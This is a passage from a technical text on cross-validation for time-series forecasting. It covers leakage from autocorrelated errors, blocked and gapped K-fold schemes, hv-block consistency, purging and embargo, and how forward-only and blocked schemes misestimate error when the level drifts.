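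The argument starts from the squared error on a single test hour. Let μ_t be the best possible forecast of y_t, its expected value given the past, and let ε_t = y_t − μ_t be the part that nobody could have forecast. Write f̂(x_t) for the forecast of the model fitted without the test fold. Then

(y_t − f̂(x_t))² = ε_t² + (μ_t − f̂(x_t))² + 2ε_t(μ_t − f̂(x_t)).

The average of ε_t² is the noise variance, σ². The average of (μ_t − f̂(x_t))² is the estimation error, which measures how far the fitted model is from the best possible one. For a forecast of a future hour, the expected squared error is the sum of these two, because future noise cannot affect the fit. Cross-validation therefore estimates this error correctly, for a model trained on that much data, if the remaining product averages zero.

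Half of that product causes no trouble. μ_t depends only on the past and ε_t is unpredictable from the past, so the two are uncorrelated. This leaves the cross term,

−2E[ε_t f̂(x_t)],

which is negative if the model tends to forecast too high exactly when the noise is positive. A model can only do this if its training data contain information about the noise in the test hour, so the cross term is leakage in mathematical form.

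If the rows are independent and the errors average zero whatever the inputs, the cross term is zero because the fitted model is independent of the test row. In a time series, ε_t can be related to the training data in two ways. The first is through correlation with the noise in other rows' targets, as in Li's experiment, where neighbouring targets shared most of their returns. For a linear model whose inputs we treat as fixed, uncorrelated errors prevent this leak, because the forecast is a weighted sum of training targets and each target contributes to the cross term its weight times the covariance between its error and ε_t.

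### Test values among the training inputs

Information also leaks through the inputs, even when the errors are uncorrelated. If hour t is in the test fold, its value is still an input in rows t + 1 to t + p, and through those rows it influences every later hour.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that the cross term between noise and estimation error is generally not zero for a finite series, even if the fitted model is the true one. The counterexample is a stationary series in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. Lusompa says that Bergmeir and colleagues treat the squared error as approximately the sum of noise and estimation error alone. They therefore assume that training rows with the test value among their inputs have a negligible effect, and don't prove it from the uncorrelated errors.

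A short series shows the effect. It starts at 1, and each of the next three values is half the previous one plus noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each new value and the one before it form a row, which gives three rows. We leave out row 1 and fit a slope to the other two by least squares, without an intercept. The fitted slope averages 0.317 if the noise in row 1 was +1 and 0.330 if it was −1, so the noise in the test row affects the fit even though all the noise values are independent. The model forecasts slightly lower on average when that noise is positive, which makes the cross-validation estimate for this row 0.013 too high, compared with a noise variance of 1.

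That is a small bias for a model fitted to only two rows, and Lusompa notes that it vanishes as the series grows, because the fitted coefficients converge to constants and a constant can't be correlated with anything. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term also can't exceed 2σ times the square root of the estimation error. For a linear model with 24 lags and 90,000 training rows, the estimation error is about 24σ²/90,000, which puts the limit at 3.3 per cent of the noise variance. The true figure is surely far lower, because reaching the limit would require the model's estimation errors to be perfectly correlated with the test noise.

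*Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017), another theoretical paper, supports this view of long series. It proves under general conditions that the K-fold estimate for dependent data converges to the right value as the series grows, and illustrates this with five folds and a model with two lags. The proof requires the estimate to change smoothly with the distribution of the data. A linear autoregression normally meets this requirement, but a nearest-neighbour model may not, because it can jump from one training point to another after a tiny change in the inputs.

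Lusompa's objection matters more on short series. The bias can differ between candidate models, so it can change which one has the lowest error estimate. It would disappear if the errors were unrelated to the inputs of all rows, past and future, a condition econometricians call strict exogeneity. Lagged inputs violate this condition because today's noise is part of tomorrow's input. Only the last observation is unaffected, because no later row contains it. Lusompa suggests methods that leave a gap around the test data for anyone worried about the bias.

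Albelali and Ahmed measured a difference of up to 20.5 per cent with LSTM networks, which the cross term of a well-specified model on a long series can't explain. The networks may have missed part of the pattern in the data. If so, their errors were correlated and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Models that miss part of the pattern

Whether errors are correlated depends on the model as well as the series. The 0.9 series is strongly autocorrelated, but a model that multiplies the previous hour's value by the right factor leaves only independent noise. A model without that lag leaves the autocorrelation in its errors, so the targets of neighbouring rows contain information about the test error.

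The nearest-neighbour model from the start of this section was an extreme case of such underfitting. Its only input was the time, and random folds made its error look ten times too small. If its input is instead the previous hour's value, the model copies the target of the training hour whose previous value is most similar, usually from a different part of the series. Its mean squared error with random folds is then about 2, of which 1 comes from the noise in the test hour and 1 from the noise in the copied hour. Its error in real use is also about 2. Only the input changed, so the missing lag caused the earlier underestimate.

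*Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes the same failure for a misspecified regression, one that is only the best approximation of its type to a more complicated relation. The errors include whatever the approximation misses, so they can be correlated, and then the training and test samples are correlated too.

Overfitting is much less of a problem than underfitting. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that an underfitted model leaves autocorrelation in its errors on new data, so cross-validation underestimates the true error, while a model with more flexibility than it needs leaves none. Random folds can therefore be trusted to reveal when a model is too complicated for the series, but they may make one that is too simple look more accurate than it is.

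### Checking the residuals

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the Ljung–Box test on the out-of-sample residuals, which are the forecast errors on the held-out data. Arrange the n residuals in order of time and compute their autocorrelations r_1, …, r_m at lags 1 to m. The test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) Σ r_k²/(n − k), summed over k = 1, …, m.

If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With m = 24, Q has an average of 24 and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 36.4.

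*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, states the condition in terms of in-sample residuals instead. The two kinds of residuals are nearly the same for small linear models on long series, but out-of-sample residuals are the better choice for flexible models. A nearest-neighbour model's training residuals, for example, are zero, so they contain no information about what the model has missed.

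The R package *forecast* has one function that runs both cross-validation and a Ljung–Box test. Its documentation, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* by Caceres and Hyndman, describes ten folds, which are random unless the user asks for blocks, and a test on 24 lags. If the test is significant, the user should regard the model as underfitted and not use the cross-validated errors.

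That rule is too strict for a long series. With about 100,000 residuals, a single autocorrelation of 0.02 adds 40 to Q, which is enough to make the test significant. But in a linear model with 24 lags, one neighbouring row has a weight of only roughly 24/90,000, so a correlation of 0.02 with that row's error is harmless. The size of the autocorrelations and how closely the model can follow individual training points are better guides.

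On a short series, by contrast, the test can miss real autocorrelation. With 200 residuals, an autocorrelation of 0.2 at one lag adds only about 8 to Q. The other lags add about 23 by chance, which brings the total to about 31, so the test will usually miss the autocorrelation.

### How the two results fit together

Li's bound and the result of Bergmeir and colleagues are compatible. The bound has to hold for every algorithm, including one that exploits any trace of the test value in the training data. For a purely autoregressive model with random folds, the mixing coefficient at the nearest training row is 1, because that row shares values with the test row. The bound therefore allows a large bias, but the actual bias can be close to zero.

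Li makes this point with a second version of the theorem, which replaces β(d) with a coefficient that counts only those differences between dependent and independent data that change the algorithm's expected loss. Li regards the autoregressive result as a case in which this coefficient is small, not as an exception to the theorem. That is a fair description, but an analyst still has to examine the cross term or the residuals to find out whether the coefficient is small for a given model.

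Li's practical advice is to avoid shuffled folds for any data with serial dependence. This is stricter than the theory behind it, since Li accepts them in the same paper for autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. The noise experiment doesn't show whether the stricter rule is needed, because its overlapping targets violate the condition that Bergmeir and colleagues set.

Contiguous blocks are still the better choice for most purposes. With K = 10, random folds and contiguous blocks both take ten fits, each on 90,000 hours. Contiguous blocks keep nearly all test hours far from the training data, which protects the estimate even when the model is underfitted or very flexible, whereas random folds are safe only if the errors are close to uncorrelated. Neither method makes up for a series that isn't stationary, although Hewamalage and colleagues consider K-fold cross-validation suitable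 for what remains after the analyst has removed a regular trend and seasonal pattern.

Random folds are hard to avoid with general machine-learning software that shuffles the data internally. Hewamalage and colleagues accept K-fold cross-validation in that case, and they recommend it for short series if the analyst checks the residuals. But the Ljung–Box test misses the most autocorrelation in short series, and the bias Lusompa describes is also largest there. Contiguous blocks therefore seem the better form of K-fold for short series too, as long as the series covers enough seasonal cycles.

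## Leaving a gap between training and test blocks

With contiguous blocks, most of the remaining leakage is near the borders. The first p training rows after a test block have test values among their inputs. If the model misses part of the pattern, training rows just before and after the block can also have errors that are correlated with those of the nearest test rows. To deal with both problems, analysts leave a gap by dropping the h observations on each side of the test block from the training data.

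In the earlier series of 20 observations in four blocks, with p = 2 and h = 2, testing on observations 6 to 10 removes rows 4, 5, 11 and 12 from the training set. The model then trains on nine rows (3 and 13 to 20) instead of 13. Rows 11 and 12 were the only training rows with test values among their inputs, so for one-step forecasts a gap of h = p after the block is just wide enough to remove the overlap.

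Rows 4 and 5 contain no test values, so dropping them only weakens the correlation between their errors and those of the first test rows. In real use, a forecaster can train on everything up to the forecast origin, so the gap before the block is optional for one-step forecasts. The gap makes sense if the newest data will also be missing from training in real use, for instance because meter readings arrive two days late. This follows from Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition that test data should have the same relation to the training data as future data will have to the record.

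### h-block, hv-block and K-fold with gaps

Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation in 1994. The analyst sets aside one observation and the h observations on each side of it, fits the model to the rest, tests it on the one observation, and repeats this for every observation. That takes one fit per observation, although *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes* (Racine, 1997) gives a much faster calculation for least squares.

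Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, replaced the single test observation with a block of 2v + 1 observations and called the method hv-block cross-validation. The test block moves forward one observation at a time, so neighbouring blocks share 2v of their 2v + 1 observations. For a series of length T, the estimate is the average loss over all T − 2v positions of the block. With v = 0 the method becomes h-block cross-validation, and if h is also 0, leave-one-out.

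The K-fold version keeps the K separate test blocks from before and adds the gaps. If B is the test block, the training set is

{s : |s − t| > h for every t in B}.

Schnaubelt attributes this version to Bergmeir and Benítez and describes it the same way, as K contiguous blocks with h observations removed on either side of the test block. But the formula he prints next to that description trims h observations from each end of the test block and puts everything else, including the trimmed observations, into the training set. Code that follows the formula will therefore produce shorter test blocks with no gap between them and the training data.

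Trimming the test block works if the trimmed observations also stay out of the training set. The analyst trains on all 90,000 hours outside the block and tests on the inner 9,952, so the gap removes about half a per cent of the test data and no training data.

The table compares the three constructions on the hourly series with h = 24, for test sets away from the ends of the series.

| Construction | Hours per test set | Number of test sets | Training hours |
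|---|---|---|---|
| h-block | 1 | 100,000 | 99,951 |
| hv-block, v = 5,000 | 10,001 | 90,000 | 89,951 |
| K-fold with gaps, K = 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 89,952 |

Each test set normally needs its own fit, so most applications use the K-fold version. For example, *Beyond average warming* uses five blocks and leaves out five daily temperature curves on each side of the test block.

### Why Racine enlarged the test block

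A result about independent data provided the reason for testing on blocks instead of single observations. In 1993 Shao studied how to choose between linear regressions with different sets of inputs. In this literature, a model is correct if it contains every input that matters, even if it also contains useless ones. A selection method is consistent if the probability that it picks the smallest correct model approaches 1 as the data grow. Leave-one-out cross-validation is not consistent, because it keeps picking models that are too large. According to *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008), Shao's result implies that cross-validation separates two correct models poorly unless the test share of the data approaches 1.

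A small example shows why. Suppose that n independent observations have a true mean of zero. The small model always forecasts zero, and the larger one forecasts the mean of its training data, so it has one useless coefficient. If the analyst averages over all possible test sets of a given size, the larger model gets the lower error estimate whenever

nȳ²/s² > 1 + n/n_c,

where ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the n observations and n_c is the number of training observations. For large n, the left side follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

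| Share of the data used for training | Right side | Chance of picking the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All but one observation | 2 | 15.7% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 3 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 11 | 0.09% |

The right side depends only on the training share, so a longer series does not help if the share stays the same. (Ordinary 10-fold cross-validation uses only ten of the possible test sets, which raises the 14.6 per cent to about 18.)

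Racine showed that h-block cross-validation is also inconsistent in Shao's sense. A gap reduces the dependence between training and test data, but the test set is still a single observation. Racine proposed growing the test block fast enough that the ratio of test to training observations goes to infinity.

An analyst estimating forecast error wants the opposite. On the learning curve used so far, a model trained on 10,000 of the 100,000 hours has an expected loss 13 per cent above the target. Keeping the useless coefficient raises the expected squared error by only about σ²/T, which is 0.001 per cent of the noise variance for the hourly series. Consistency in Shao's sense is useful for identifying which inputs belong in the model, but it does little to improve forecasts.

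### The missing proof

Racine argued that hv-block cross-validation is consistent because it meets the conditions of Shao's proof, but he did not prove consistency directly. Shao's proof covers test sets that form a balanced incomplete block design. In such a design, every observation is in the same number of test sets, and every pair of observations is together in the same number of test sets.

Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, showed that the argument fails. With ten observations and v = 2, there are six test blocks, from 1–5 to 6–10. Observation 1 is in one of them and observation 5 is in five. Observations 5 and 6 are together in four blocks, while 1 and 10 are never together. Of the 64 later papers citing Racine that Zheng checked, ten had repeated the mistake and none of the others had pointed it out.

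The imbalance becomes extreme under Racine's condition. If the test block covers 90,001 of the 100,000 hours, it can start at only 10,000 positions, so about 80,000 hours in the middle are in every test block and the model never trains on them. All the training data come from roughly the first 14 and last 14 months of the series, which is a poor basis for choosing a model if those months are unusual.

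Zheng concluded that the consistency of hv-block cross-validation is an open question, and no proof for general stationary series seems to have appeared since. The method may well be consistent, and in the zero-mean example it is, even without a balanced design. The squared training mean, which penalizes the larger model, is of order 1/n_c. The chance agreement between the training and test means, which can favour the larger model, is only of order 1/√(n_c n_v), where n_v is the test block size. As n_v/n_c grows, the penalty outweighs the chance agreement. Racine's simulations also support the method, since hv-block picked the right model more reliably than h-block or ordinary cross-validation when the series was long.

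### Test-block size on short series

Consistency describes what happens as a series grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues instead studied short series, mostly with 100 observations, and calculated how often each scheme picks the worse of two Bayesian regressions. When the data were dependent, the choice of v mattered far more than that of h. The test block had to be long enough to capture how the series moves from one value to the next. But widening either the block or the gap leaves fewer observations for training, so the rate of wrong choices fell and then rose as v or h increased.

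The schemes in Cooper and colleagues' study also erred in the opposite direction from Shao's. With strong dependence, they tended to pick the simpler model even though the larger one was better. Shrinking the training set, as Racine's condition requires, would probably make that worse. Shao's result is compatible with theirs because Shao compares models that are all correct, whereas both of Cooper and colleagues' candidates lacked inputs that mattered.

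A larger test block also allows the joint scoring described earlier, which is impossible with h-block because it tests only one value at a time. With the strongest dependence, separate scoring picked the worse model almost every time. Cooper and colleagues recommend separate scores as a quick first pass when dependence is weak, and joint scores when it is strong or the first pass gives no clear winner.

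### Targets that span several periods

In finance, a target often covers many periods, like the 20-period returns in the noise experiment, so the targets of neighbouring rows overlap. Marcos López de Prado's book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) popularised two remedies under the names purging and embargo. Purging deletes every training row whose target period overlaps a test row's. An embargo deletes more training rows right after the test block, often a small percentage of the whole series, to cover dependence that outlasts the overlap. There is no embargo before the block because the inputs of earlier rows can't contain test values.

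Li treats purging and embargo as the same operation, since both separate the training and test data by enough time for the dependence to fade. When the target spans H periods and the embargo is h, Li leaves out H observations before the test block and H + h after it.

Suppose the electricity model now forecasts total demand over the next week (168 hours) from 24 hourly lags. The 167 rows before the test block and the 167 rows after it have targets that overlap with test targets. The next 24 rows have inputs that are part of the last test target. The analyst therefore has to drop 167 rows before the block and 191 after it, a total of 0.4 per cent of the training set.

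Purging removes many more rows when the span is much longer. If the target were total demand over the next year, purging would remove about 17,550 rows by the same count, a fifth of the training set. Li notes that once the span or the memory of the series approaches the length of a block, the analyst has to choose between keeping the leak and deleting most of the data.

When each target spans several periods, a gap at least as long as that span is safe. A shorter gap may be enough. In Li's experiment on pure noise, the targets spanned 20 periods, but the false correlation disappeared with a gap of 14. Whether a shorter gap is enough depends on the model, though, and the analyst usually can't know in advance.

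### Choosing the width

Schnaubelt advises choosing the gap h so that observations at least h apart are independent. Taken literally, this would require an impractically long gap for electricity demand, because demand at noon today is correlated with demand at noon a year ago. Leakage comes mostly from dependence that the model fails to explain, so the residuals are a better guide to h than the series itself.

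For one-step forecasts of the hourly series with 24 lags, the gap h must be at least 24. The closest training target is then 25 hours from the test block, so the gap also covers any residual autocorrelation that fades within a day. If the residuals stay correlated for two days, h should be about 48.

A more cautious analyst might want the values themselves to be nearly independent across the gap. In the series with the factor 0.9, the correlation shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 9.5 hours. Li recommends an embargo several times this long. Adding five times 9.5 hours to the 24 lags gives an embargo of about 72 hours, for which Li's upper limit on the mixing coefficient is 0.003.

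In *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026) combined readings from several cheap sensors that measure fine particles in the air. They cut one record into seven-day blocks, left 36 hours between them, and assigned whole blocks to training, validation, calibration or testing. They chose 36 hours because the autocorrelation of the residuals was outside the 95 per cent band around zero at a lag of 24 hours but inside it at 36.

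The autocorrelation left the band again at 48 and 72 hours. Aytin and colleagues attribute this to multi-day periodic effects, which they distinguish from the short-range dependence that causes leakage. A simple daily cycle would also explain it. Values 36 hours apart are at opposite points of a 24-hour cycle, so the cycle contributes a negative correlation that can cancel any remaining positive dependence. The residuals were differences between the sensor readings and a reference instrument, so no fitted model had removed a daily cycle from them. Removing the cycle first and then checking every lag up to about a week would be safer than stopping at the first selected lag inside the band.

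Like the Ljung–Box test, the band is too strict for long records and too lenient for short ones. It is about ±0.006 with 100,000 residuals and ±0.14 with 200. An analyst can also compute the error estimate for several gap widths and see where it stops changing, though each width requires ten more fits.

Theorists disagree on how h should grow with the length of the series, T. Burman, Chow and Nolan made it a fixed share of T because the form of the dependence is usually unknown, a choice Cooper and colleagues describe as conservative. In *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use K-fold splits with gaps to estimate the effects of monetary policy. Their theory requires the gap to grow with T, but more slowly. Slow growth is enough because they assume that dependence fades exponentially, so the part of their error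 probability that comes from dependence between the blocks also falls exponentially as the gap widens.

For the hourly series of 100,000 observations, a gap of 5 per cent would be 5,000 hours on each side, about 70 times the cautious width of 72 hours. The analyst doesn't need such a wide margin because a series this long has enough data to measure the dependence.

### What the gap costs

With h = 24 and K = 10, the gaps remove 48 of the 90,000 training hours in each round, or only 24 when the test block is the first or last, because it then has training data on one side. On the same learning curve as before, losing 48 hours raises the expected loss by about 0.00002.

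| Test set | Gap on each side | Training hours left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 10,000 hours | None | 90,000 | 1.067 |
| One block of 10,000 hours | 24 hours | 89,952 | 1.067 |
| One block of 10,000 hours | Three months | about 85,600 | 1.068 |
| One block of 10,000 hours | Both neighbouring blocks | 70,000 | 1.076 |
| A random tenth of the days | 24 hours | about 73,000 | 1.074 |
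| A random tenth of the hours | 24 hours | about 570 | 1.84 |

Leaving a gap of three months on each side of the test block removes 5 per cent of the training data. It also raises the estimate from 0.0034 above the target of 1.063 to 0.0051 above it. A gap that wide would be hard to justify unless the residuals stay correlated for months.

*On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) goes further and leaves out the whole block on either side of the test block. With K = 10, the excess would be 0.012, more than three times what it is without a gap. An excess that large may be acceptable when the aim is only to set one tuning parameter, as in that paper, but it is a serious drawback when the aim is to estimate the error itself.

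The last two rows of the table show that gaps work only with long test blocks. If the test set is a random tenth of the hours, an hour can stay in the training set only if none of the 48 hours around it is in the test set. The chance of that is 0.9⁴⁸, or 0.6 per cent.

A gap also removes a larger share of the training data when the series is short. Yu and colleagues use 468 months of data and 12 lags of each economic indicator. With five blocks and a gap of 12 months on each side, a model tested on a middle block would lose 24 of about 374 training months, or 6 per cent.

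### When a gap does nothing useful

On a long series with few blocks, there is little leakage for a gap to remove. Even if leakage let the model perfectly forecast all 216 test hours that are followed by training data within 24 hours, the estimated loss would fall by only 0.2 per cent. A 24-hour gap does so little harm that the analyst may as well include it, but it should hardly change the result. If the result changes noticeably, the cause is more likely to be a mistake in building the rows than autocorrelation.

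A gap is also unnecessary if the model leaves only unpredictable errors. Burman and Nolan (1992) argued in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions* that ordinary cross-validation works for observations with a martingale-like structure, which roughly means that the past does not help to predict the errors. They worked this out for stationary Markov processes, in which the next value depends only on the current one, and used cross-validation to choose among flexible curves for the one-step forecast. The series with the factor 0.9 is a stationary Markov process.

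In a series with long memory, by contrast, no practical gap is wide enough to remove the dependence. If the correlation at a distance of d hours is d^(−0.4), it is 0.28 at 24 hours, 0.06 at 1,000 hours and still 0.03 at 10,000. Widening the gap from a day to more than a year would remove a fifth of the training data and still leave some dependence. Rabinowicz and Rosset correct the estimate instead of deleting data, and their bias-corrected cross-validation is unbiased in many settings where the standard version is not.

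A gap also cannot help when the process changes over time. Suppose heat pumps spread through the town during the seventh year and change how demand responds to cold weather. A model tested on the eighth year has learned the new pattern from years nine to eleven, and removing a few days or months around the test block leaves most of those years in the training data. A forecaster at the start of the eighth year would have had only a few months of the new pattern to learn from.

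## Testing only on later data, and what happens when the process changes

A model that trains only on data from before its test period can't use information from the future. In the heat-pump example, a model tested on the eighth year would train on only the first seven, as a forecaster at the time had to. A holdout runs this kind of test once and other schemes repeat it, but all of them leave shorter training sets or less test data.

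Tashman (2000) recommended moving the forecast origin forward, re-estimating the coefficients and using several test periods. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that Tashman wanted enough forecasts at every horizon and an error figure that does not depend on one phase of the business cycle. The second reason matters more for the running example, because a long holdout on hourly data already gives thousands of one-step errors.

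### Growing windows, rolling windows and repeated holdouts

Number the times from 0 to T − 1, start testing at time s₀, and divide the rest of the series into m test blocks of b observations. Block i, counting from 0, starts at sᵢ = s₀ + ib, and its test set is {sᵢ, …, sᵢ + b − 1}. The training sets are

- growing window: {0, …, sᵢ − 1}
- rolling window of length w: {sᵢ − w, …, sᵢ − 1}.

For the hourly series with s₀ = 50,000, five blocks of 10,000 hours and w = 50,000, this gives the following splits.

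| Test hours | Growing window trains on | Rolling window trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000–59,999 | 0–49,999 | 0–49,999 |
| 60,000–69,999 | 0–59,999 | 10,000–59,999 |
| 70,000–79,999 | 0–69,999 | 20,000–69,999 |
| 80,000–89,999 | 0–79,999 | 30,000–79,999 |
| 90,000–99,999 | 0–89,999 | 40,000–89,999 |

The growing window suits a model that will train on the whole record when it goes into use. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses it and reports that most practitioners prefer it, especially for short series. (The same study cites Bergmeir and Benítez in support of rolling-origin evaluation as the most appropriate approach, although their own recommendation, for stationary series, was blocked cross-validation.)

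A rolling window drops the oldest data as it moves. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, this makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past almost no weight. It can help autoregressive machine-learning models, which give a row from eleven years ago the same weight as one from last week. For short series, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest letting the window grow until it is long enough, then rolling it.

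Schnaubelt also describes a version in which each model forecasts everything after its training data, up to the end of the series. In the example, five models would be tested on the last 10,000 hours and only one on hours 50,000 to 59,999. This gives recent data more weight, but some of the forecasts for those data come from models whose training data ended years earlier.

A repeated holdout picks its split dates at random. Cerqueira and colleagues use ten such dates, each time training on the 60 per cent of the series before the date and testing on the 10 per cent after it. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured cross-validation because it averaged over many folds, while the holdout had only one test period.

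In the hourly series, the random date falls between hours 60,000 and 90,000. Ten test periods of 10,000 hours overlap a good deal, so on average they cover about 34,000 different hours. Hours in the middle of the range are almost certain to be tested at least once. Over the last 1,000 hours, the chance falls from about 29 per cent to almost zero, which is a drawback if the most recent data most resemble the future.

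With all these schemes, the average loss over a long test period is a sound estimate of the expected losses in that period, even if the series is not stationary. Once training ends, the fitted model is fixed, and the gap between each later loss and its expected value given the past is unpredictable. Li points out that the standard theory for such gaps therefore applies without any assumption about how fast dependence fades. These gaps average out over time, though the expected losses themselves may be different in the next period.

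### Li's inequality

Let r be the smallest fraction of the series that any split uses for training, and c the fraction that the splits test between them. Let q be the largest fraction that any split uses as training data from after one of its own test points. Li proves that every scheme satisfies

r + c ≤ 1 + q.

The inequality follows from counting observations before and after the earliest test point in the whole scheme. All tested observations are at this point or later, so at most (1 − c)T observations come before it. The split that tests this point trains on at least rT observations, so at least rT − (1 − c)T of them come after it. By definition, the number of training observations after it is at most qT, so rT − (1 − c)T ≤ qT. Dividing by T gives the inequality.

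| Scheme | r | c | q | r + c | 1 + q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cross-validation, K = 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Growing window, last half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Growing window, last nine tenths | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holdout, last tenth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated holdout, 60 and 10 per cent | 0.6 | about 0.34 | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |

If the training data always come before the test data, q is zero and r + c can't exceed 1, so an analyst who tests only on later data has to choose between large training sets and broad testing. Blocked cross-validation allows both by also training on data from after the test block, and it uses no more of that data than the inequality requires.

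The later data can't be far away either. A split that trains on 90 per cent of the series leaves out only 10,000 hours, and these include every hour from the first test hour up to the next training hour. Any scheme with r = 0.9 that also trains on later data therefore has a test hour with later training data at most 10,000 hours away, however the analyst arranges the blocks.

Because r depends only on the worst split, it is the same for the growing window as for a single holdout on the last half. But the growing window's five training sets average 70 per cent of the series, against 50 per cent for the holdout. For m equal test blocks, Li shows that the average training share of a forward-only scheme is at most 1 − c(m + 1)/(2m). A forward-only scheme that tested the whole series (c = 1) would train on less than half of it on average and have no training data for the first block.

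Leaving part of the record untested also limits how accurately we can estimate the average loss over the whole record. Li imagines two processes that produce the same losses in the tested part but whose expected losses differ by Δ in the rest. Any estimate based only on the tested losses will be the same for both, so for at least one process it will be off by at least (1 − c)Δ/2, where c is the fraction tested. If half the series goes untested, that is a quarter of Δ. For someone forecasting next year, this matters mainly if the conditions of the untested years can return.

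### Pessimism from short training sets

On a stationary series, the early models raise the error estimate because they have little training data. The table averages each learning curve from the first section (1 + 20/√n for the flexible model and 1.07 + 2/√n for the simple one) over the training sets in each scheme.

| Scheme | Flexible model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Target: all 100,000 hours | 1.063 | 1.076 |
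| Blocked cross-validation, K = 10 | 1.067 | 1.077 |
| Growing window, last half, five blocks | 1.077 | 1.078 |
| Repeated holdout, 60,000 training hours | 1.082 | 1.078 |
| Growing window, last nine tenths, nine blocks | 1.105 | 1.080 |

The growing window over the last half overstates the flexible model's loss by 1.3 per cent. That may be acceptable in a reported figure, but it shrinks the flexible model's lead over the simple one from 0.013 to 0.001, which ordinary sampling noise could easily reverse. Under the last two schemes, the simple model scores better even without noise, because much or all of the training uses fewer than about 66,000 hours, the length at which the two curves cross.

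Li advises reporting each block's error next to the size of its training set, so that readers can extrapolate the trend to the full series. A single model's error also depends on how hard each period was to forecast, which makes the trend harder to see. The difference between two models on the same block is easier to interpret. In the example, the flexible model is 0.010 worse than the simple one when trained on 50,000 hours of data and 0.010 better when trained on 90,000, so the analyst has good reason to expect a larger lead at 100,000.

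Rankings can also change between forward-only schemes for reasons unrelated to training size. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) forecasts particulate air pollution up to seven days ahead. On a single split, XGBoost beat persistence, which repeats the last observed value, at every horizon. When the forecast origin moved forward month by month, XGBoost no longer beat persistence at every horizon, and an ARIMA model with seasonal terms did better than XGBoost at every horizon.

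A related study of many monitoring stations, *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), shows how hard such reversals are to interpret. Its single-split models did not train on the final quarter of the history before the evaluation. At the median European station, their training data ended about 637 days before testing began, while the rolling-origin models trained on everything up to each origin. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of testing from many origins with that of old training data.

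### A level that drifts upward

So far the process has stayed the same, and blocked cross-validation has done better in the comparison. Now suppose the level of the series rises linearly by a total of a over the sample and keeps rising at the same rate afterwards. Time runs from 0 at the start of the sample to 1 at its end, so the level at time u is au. The model forecasts the mean of its training data.

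The training mean equals the level at the average time of the training data. If the centre of a test period is D away from that time, the drift adds D²a² to the expected squared error. The level also varies within the test period, which adds another (0.1²/12)a², or about 0.0008a², for a period of length 0.1.

**In real use**, the model trains on times 0 to 1, which average 0.5. The next tenth of data is centred at 1.05, so D = 0.55 and the drift adds 0.303a².

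With **random 10-fold**, the training points have an average time of about 0.5, and the test points are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their average squared distance from 0.5 is 1/12, so the drift adds about 0.083a².

**Blocked 10-fold** moves the average training time slightly away from the test block. When the block centred at c is held out, the average training time is (0.5 − 0.1c)/0.9, so D = (c − 0.5)/0.9. From the last block back to the sixth, D² is 0.250, 0.151, 0.077, 0.028 and 0.003, and the first to fifth blocks have the same values in that order. The average D² over all ten blocks is 0.102, or 0.103 when the spread of times within each block is included.

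**The growing window's** training sets end at s = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each set's average time is s/2, and the next test block is centred at s + 0.05, so D = s/2 + 0.05. The five values of D² are 0.090, 0.123, 0.160, 0.203 and 0.250, which average 0.165, or 0.166 with the spread included.

**The 10 per cent holdout** trains on times 0 to 0.9, which average 0.45, and tests on times around 0.95, so D is 0.5 and the drift adds 0.251a².

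Every scheme underestimates the increase in forecast error, and blocked cross-validation shows only a third of it. For most test blocks, the training data include both lower and higher levels, so their mean is close to the test block's level. But the deployed model is trained only on lower levels and has to forecast higher ones.

The growing window is too optimistic for another reason. Its early models average over a shorter period than the final model will, so their means are less out of date. Short training sets make the estimate too high on a stationary series but can make it too low on a drifting one. Looking at the blocks separately helps here too. The distances D rise from 0.30 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, and one more step gives the correct 0.55, though noise would hide such a regular pattern in real data.

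A rolling window correctly estimates the error from drift if the deployed model will use the same window. With w equal to half the series, D is 0.30 for all five test blocks and also for the next tenth of data. The estimate is 0.091a², which matches the error from drift that the deployed model will have. This estimate would be far too low for a model trained on the whole record.

The underestimate can also lead to the wrong choice of model. Suppose the noise around the rising level is independent from hour to hour, with standard deviation σ. Persistence then has a mean squared error of 2σ² from the noise in the last value and the next one, plus almost no drift error. The training mean has an error of σ² plus its drift error, so persistence is better once that drift error exceeds σ².

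| | Drift error | Persistence has the lower error if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.303a² | 1.8σ |
| Holdout, last tenth | 0.251a² | 2.0σ |
| Growing window, last half | 0.166a² | 2.5σ |
| Blocked cross-validation, K = 10 | 0.103a² | 3.1σ |
| Random 10-fold | 0.083a² | 3.5σ |

If the level rises by 1.8 to 3.1 standard deviations of the noise, blocked cross-validation picks the training mean even though persistence would do better. A longer series won't correct this, because the drift errors depend only on the total rise.

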